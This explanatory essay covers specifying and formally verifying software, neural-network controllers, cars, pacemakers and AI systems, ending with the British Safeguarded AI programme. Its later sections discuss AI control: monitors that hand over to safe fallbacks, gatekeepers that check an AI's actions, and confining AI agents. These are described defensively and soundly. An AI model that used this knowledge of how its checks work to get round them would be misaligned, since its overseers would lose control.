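Automated bug-finding usually depends on a signal that would indicate a bug in any program. In one search for security flaws, Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and standard tools reveal it. But a logic error, such as a shop's software refunding £40 instead of £20, leaves the program running normally.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with this kind of error. (In software testing, an oracle is any means of distinguishing right results from wrong ones.) The paper defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. It tests four ways of using language models to find such bugs, both on known past bugs and in a search for new ones. The simplest methods worked best, which suggests that a model can often infer an implicit rule well enough to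 detect a violation without an elaborate setup. This result also makes the missing comparison in the Agent SDK case more important.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a Claude agent read the names, comments and documentation in more than 100 popular Python packages and propose properties that the code should have. The agent then tested those properties on many generated inputs. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% of them valid, but only 32% worth reporting to the developers. Of the reports that Claude ranked highest, 86% were valid.

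One property was that samples from the Wald distribution should be positive, because the distribution has only positive values. NumPy, a numerical library, sometimes returned negative samples because of a rounding problem. Claude's proposed fix was wrong, but the researchers traced the cause and the developers accepted a correction.

Another rule was that different inputs to a hash function should give different hashes. Strictly speaking this is false, and so unprovable, because a fixed-length hash has fewer possible values than there are inputs. Testing it still exposed a function that gave every list the same hash. A rule for finding bugs can be sloppier than a specification. Maaz and colleagues illustrate the method with a test for a sorting function that checks only that the output is in order, so a program that always returns the empty list would pass.

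The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a date that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The researchers wrote that when code contains an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, explains in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that testing and scanning find many problems but can't show that none remain. A proof can show this, but only for the property someone stated. For most business software, fixing a long list of bugs may still be worth more than proving one narrow property, and developers can already do it.

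### What would count as evidence

The forecasts are vague enough that almost any outcome could seem to confirm them. More specific observations would help:

| Forecast | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kleppmann: verification goes mainstream | Ordinary product teams maintain specifications and reject code changes that fail a proof | Proofs stay cheap for years, but only security and infrastructure teams use them |
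| De Moura: a verified software stack | A widely used application has a proof that connects to proofs of its libraries, compiler and operating system | Verified parts multiply, but their definitions do not match |
| Dodds: progress stalls after compilers and kernels | Verified compilers and kernels become common, while browsers and word processors have no agreed specification | Rival makers of PDF readers or browsers accept one complete specification |
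| Keles: no uniform notion of correctness close to users | Teams prove separate properties of their interfaces, with little in common between products | One specification of a correct interface works for many different products |

The most informative result in the near future might be a verified browser component with an agreed specification. Site isolation is a plausible candidate. It keeps pages from different websites in separate processes, so that a malicious page cannot read somebody's email from another tab. Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, uses it as a case study in building oracles for logic bugs. A first attempt at a specification might be

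reads(p, d) ⇒ site(p) = site(d) ∨ shared(d, site(p))

where p is a process, d is a piece of data, and "shared" means that p's site is allowed to have it. Pages routinely show images and run scripts from other sites, so most of the work would go into defining "shared". Chrome's developers could choose a definition and prove that their code meets it, much as MIT's researchers did for crashes in FSCQ. It would be stronger evidence against Dodds if the makers of Firefox and Safari adopted the same definition, although even then nobody would have specified the rest of the browser.

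## Can the behaviour of physical systems and AI models be specified?

A specification for a compression library describes only data inside the computer. A specification for a collision-avoidance system also has to describe two aircraft, including how fast they fly and turn. In Zave and Jackson's condition, these descriptions are assumptions about the environment. A proof checker can confirm that safety follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. People have to check the assumptions by measuring real aircraft, and their measurements cover only the conditions they tested.

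### Two aircraft on a collision course

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it gives one of five pieces of advice: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a 2 GB table. To save memory, researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together the networks need less than 3 MB. Each one receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores the five options. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

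*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks, each of which has 300 units that compute max(0, x). If we knew which units output zero, only linear arithmetic would remain, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The tool considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, and it often finished after doing so for about a tenth of the units.

One property covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. With distance ρ in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, it is

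if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

Here θ is the direction of the intruder, and ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own, so ψ = π means the two headings are opposite. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours.

But the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, no turn of 3 degrees per second can keep them even 500 feet apart. A network could have this property and still give every warning too late.

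Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strict. The only other property found to fail exposed a real fault, an input for which a network's output did not match the table.

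None of these properties is about collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added a model of how the aircraft move and tried to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided the near-collisions into about 1.3 million groups and worked backwards from each one, a second at a time, to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft safely out of range.

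The backward search usually found a near-collision within a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes up from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the aircraft back into danger. Random simulation would probably have missed some of the others. In 150 million simulated encounters, the fastest aircraft to have a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the search found near-collisions at 882 and 964.

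Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a different remedy, which combines the networks with lookup tables that engineers can prove correct.

The requirement was easy to specify, because everyone agrees that aircraft should stay apart and distance is already a number. It was harder to connect a network's advice to the movement of two aircraft, and the proof still doesn't cover an intruder aircraft that turns.

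### How far behind should a car drive?

No car can meet the requirement "never be in an accident", because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop other cars from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, instead require that a car never *cause* an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

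The simplest formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car accelerates at a during its reaction time of ρ seconds, then brakes at b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

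Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

Because the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, the gap between them is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped, so it is enough to compare their stopping distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove by induction over time that a car which responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front.

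The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody can know exactly:

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| The rear car takes 2 seconds to react | 91 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2, perhaps on a slippery road | 117 m |

If the rear car keeps 56.5 metres away and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car can hit it at about 6 metres per second. The theorem still holds because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 metres per second squared or less. Assuming that every car can stop instantly would remove this risk but require gaps too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers. A single operator could make such choices for the driverless metro in Paris, but nobody controls all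 the other drivers on a public road.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that the wide variation in road conditions makes it hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much. The rules also leave out some events entirely. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) calls one such exclusion "no comet".

The formula also takes the distance and speed of the car in front as given, although the self-driving car has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this separately, using statistics. They aim for at most one fatal error in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every software change, so they propose combining independent sensing systems instead. If two systems each make a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and their errors are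 independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The errors may not be independent, however, because conditions such as heavy fog might easily affect both systems.

With RSS, engineers can avoid having to verify the main controller, a practical advantage that matters for AI more generally. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which any controller, however complicated, may drive while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, a monitor hands control to a simple backup that brakes, so engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

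### A pacemaker that keeps to its limits

In 2007 the manufacturer Boston Scientific released the ordinary-language specification of an older pacemaker as a challenge for formal methods researchers. Several groups formalised it. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues (2012) used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters.

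This kind of pacemaker is connected to an upper chamber of the heart, the atrium, and a lower one, the ventricle. If the atrium beats and the ventricle does not follow, the pacemaker makes it beat. With limits of 60 and 120 beats per minute, two of the requirements are:

- The gap between two beats of the ventricle is never more than 1,000 milliseconds.
- The pacemaker never triggers a beat less than 500 milliseconds after the previous one.

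These are easy to formalise because doctors already set such devices by numbers like these. The proof also needs a model of the heart. Jiang and colleagues let the model's heart beat at many different times, so that it covered both healthy and diseased rhythms. They did not try to predict any particular patient's heart.

A pacemaker can meet both requirements and still turn a healthy rhythm into a dangerous one. In some patients, a beat of the ventricle can travel backwards and set off the atrium, say 200 milliseconds later. The pacemaker registers this as a normal beat of the atrium and triggers the ventricle once 500 milliseconds have passed since the last ventricular beat, as the second requirement requires. The new beat also travels backwards, and while this loop continues, the heart beats 120 times a minute with every gap within the limits.

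Doctors already knew about these loops, and pacemakers have algorithms to break them. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the problem by modelling the pacemaker and the heart together, then checked the correction. Someone still had to know about backward conduction and include it in the model. An upper limit on heart rate cannot replace that knowledge, because 120 beats a minute is fine for a patient climbing stairs but bad for one who is asleep.

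### Recognising a pedestrian

The aircraft, the car and the pacemaker all have requirements about distances, speeds or times. For a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, the obvious specification is

for every image x, detect(x) = "pedestrian" ⇔ x shows a pedestrian

The right-hand side has no mathematical definition. Somebody would have to specify which combinations of pixels show a person, including a person who is half hidden by a van, in a wheelchair or in a carnival costume, but excluding a life-size poster of one. A formula that could do this would itself be an excellent pedestrian detector, so the neural network would be unnecessary.

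Researchers often prove a different property, local robustness. Katz and colleagues define it roughly as follows for an input x and a small number δ:

if no part of x′ differs from the same part of x by more than δ, the network gives x and x′ the same label

For an image, this means that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels does not change the network's answer. This property is useful because tiny changes can fool many networks. But a network that never reports a pedestrian has it for every image. The property also covers only images close to the chosen ones, and when a person steps to the left, many pixels change so much that the new image is no longer close to the original.

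*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes modelling sensor data and perception as a fundamental challenge for formal methods. It belongs to a line of work in which researchers estimate from data how large the perception errors are in different situations, then verify the rest of the system for errors up to that size. The result is a probability that is reliable only while the system meets conditions like those in the data. People also have to label the data, so human judgement replaces the missing definition.

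### Guaranteed safe AI

Most of what people want from a general-purpose AI model is hard to specify formally, more like recognising a pedestrian than keeping a safe distance. "Never help anyone cause serious harm" is a reasonable requirement for a chatbot, but it can't be checked from the chatbot's text alone, because the same paragraph about a poison might help a doctor or a murderer.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over AI that exceeds human abilities. They expect AI to write the proofs, and they hope researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

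Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For an AI that runs a power grid, the goal might be

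P(blackout today | the AI's plan) ≤ 1 in a million

where the world model supplies the probability. The grid's operators would let the AI carry out a plan only if it passed this check.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but only approximate ones about the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for deriving what will happen. Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are also among the hardest to model. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the present state of the world, which is often impossible to collect. He also doubts that AI will improve the models enough before AI itself becomes dangerous.

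One of supporters' replies is that the engineers who design a complicated system usually have an informal argument for why it works, and AI could help them turn it into a model and a proof. The progress in proofs since Dickson wrote makes this more plausible for machines that people designed. It helps less with the human body, because a checker can test an AI's proof within minutes, while testing its model of how a new virus spreads requires slower experiments.

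Another reply is that a model does not need to predict what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that might. RSS works this way. It assumes a maximum for how hard the front car can brake, but does not predict when the car will brake. The drawback is excessive caution. A model of a chatbot's users that allowed for every possible reaction would include someone who would misuse almost any answer, so the chatbot could say very little.

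The most convincing reply is that narrower guarantees are still valuable. Nobody can prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, but a company could try to prove, for a machine that makes DNA to order, that

made(sequence) ⇒ approved(sequence)

This needs no biology, but it leaves the judgement about harm to whoever approves the sequences, and it doesn't help if somebody tampers with the machine or builds another one. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals for secure hardware partly follow this approach. Similarly, engineers could verify the software that confines an AI agent to certain files and network connections, much as seL4 confined the attackers on Boeing's helicopter.

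Dickson's objections are strong against a proof that an AI will never cause serious harm, since nobody has shown how to write the world model or the definition of harm. They are much weaker against a monitor that triggers a safe fallback, but this design requires that a fallback exists and that the monitor can measure when to use it. A car meets both requirements because it can brake when the gap ahead is too small. A chatbot can fall back on refusing to answer, but there is no formula for when it should.

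### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop and test these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. It started in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that check what it does.

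In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced two of the nine teams that would work on quantitative safety guarantees for applications. ARIA then cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI models and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, so there was less reason to develop specialised ones.

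It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither gives the difficulty of specifying physical systems as the reason, so the change is not evidence that such systems cannot be specified. But the programme has postponed much of the work that would have tested whether they can be.

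By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It was still building and testing its open-source toolkit. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as finished and others as continuing, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability guarantees for the separate parts of a system.

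The programme's most concrete physical application is in the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. The team is now working with companies to test AI tools based on these models. The interviews were necessary because no standard defines how a medicine supply chain works, just as none defines what a shop's refund rule means.

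The thesis acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme is therefore developing ways for people to write and audit them, and software that checks whether new observations still fit the model. A verified controller could then hand over to a backup when, for instance, the brakes are weaker than the model allows. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity funding, Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". She lists power grids and medical-device controllers among possible later uses, and has left open whether there will be another funding round in 2027.
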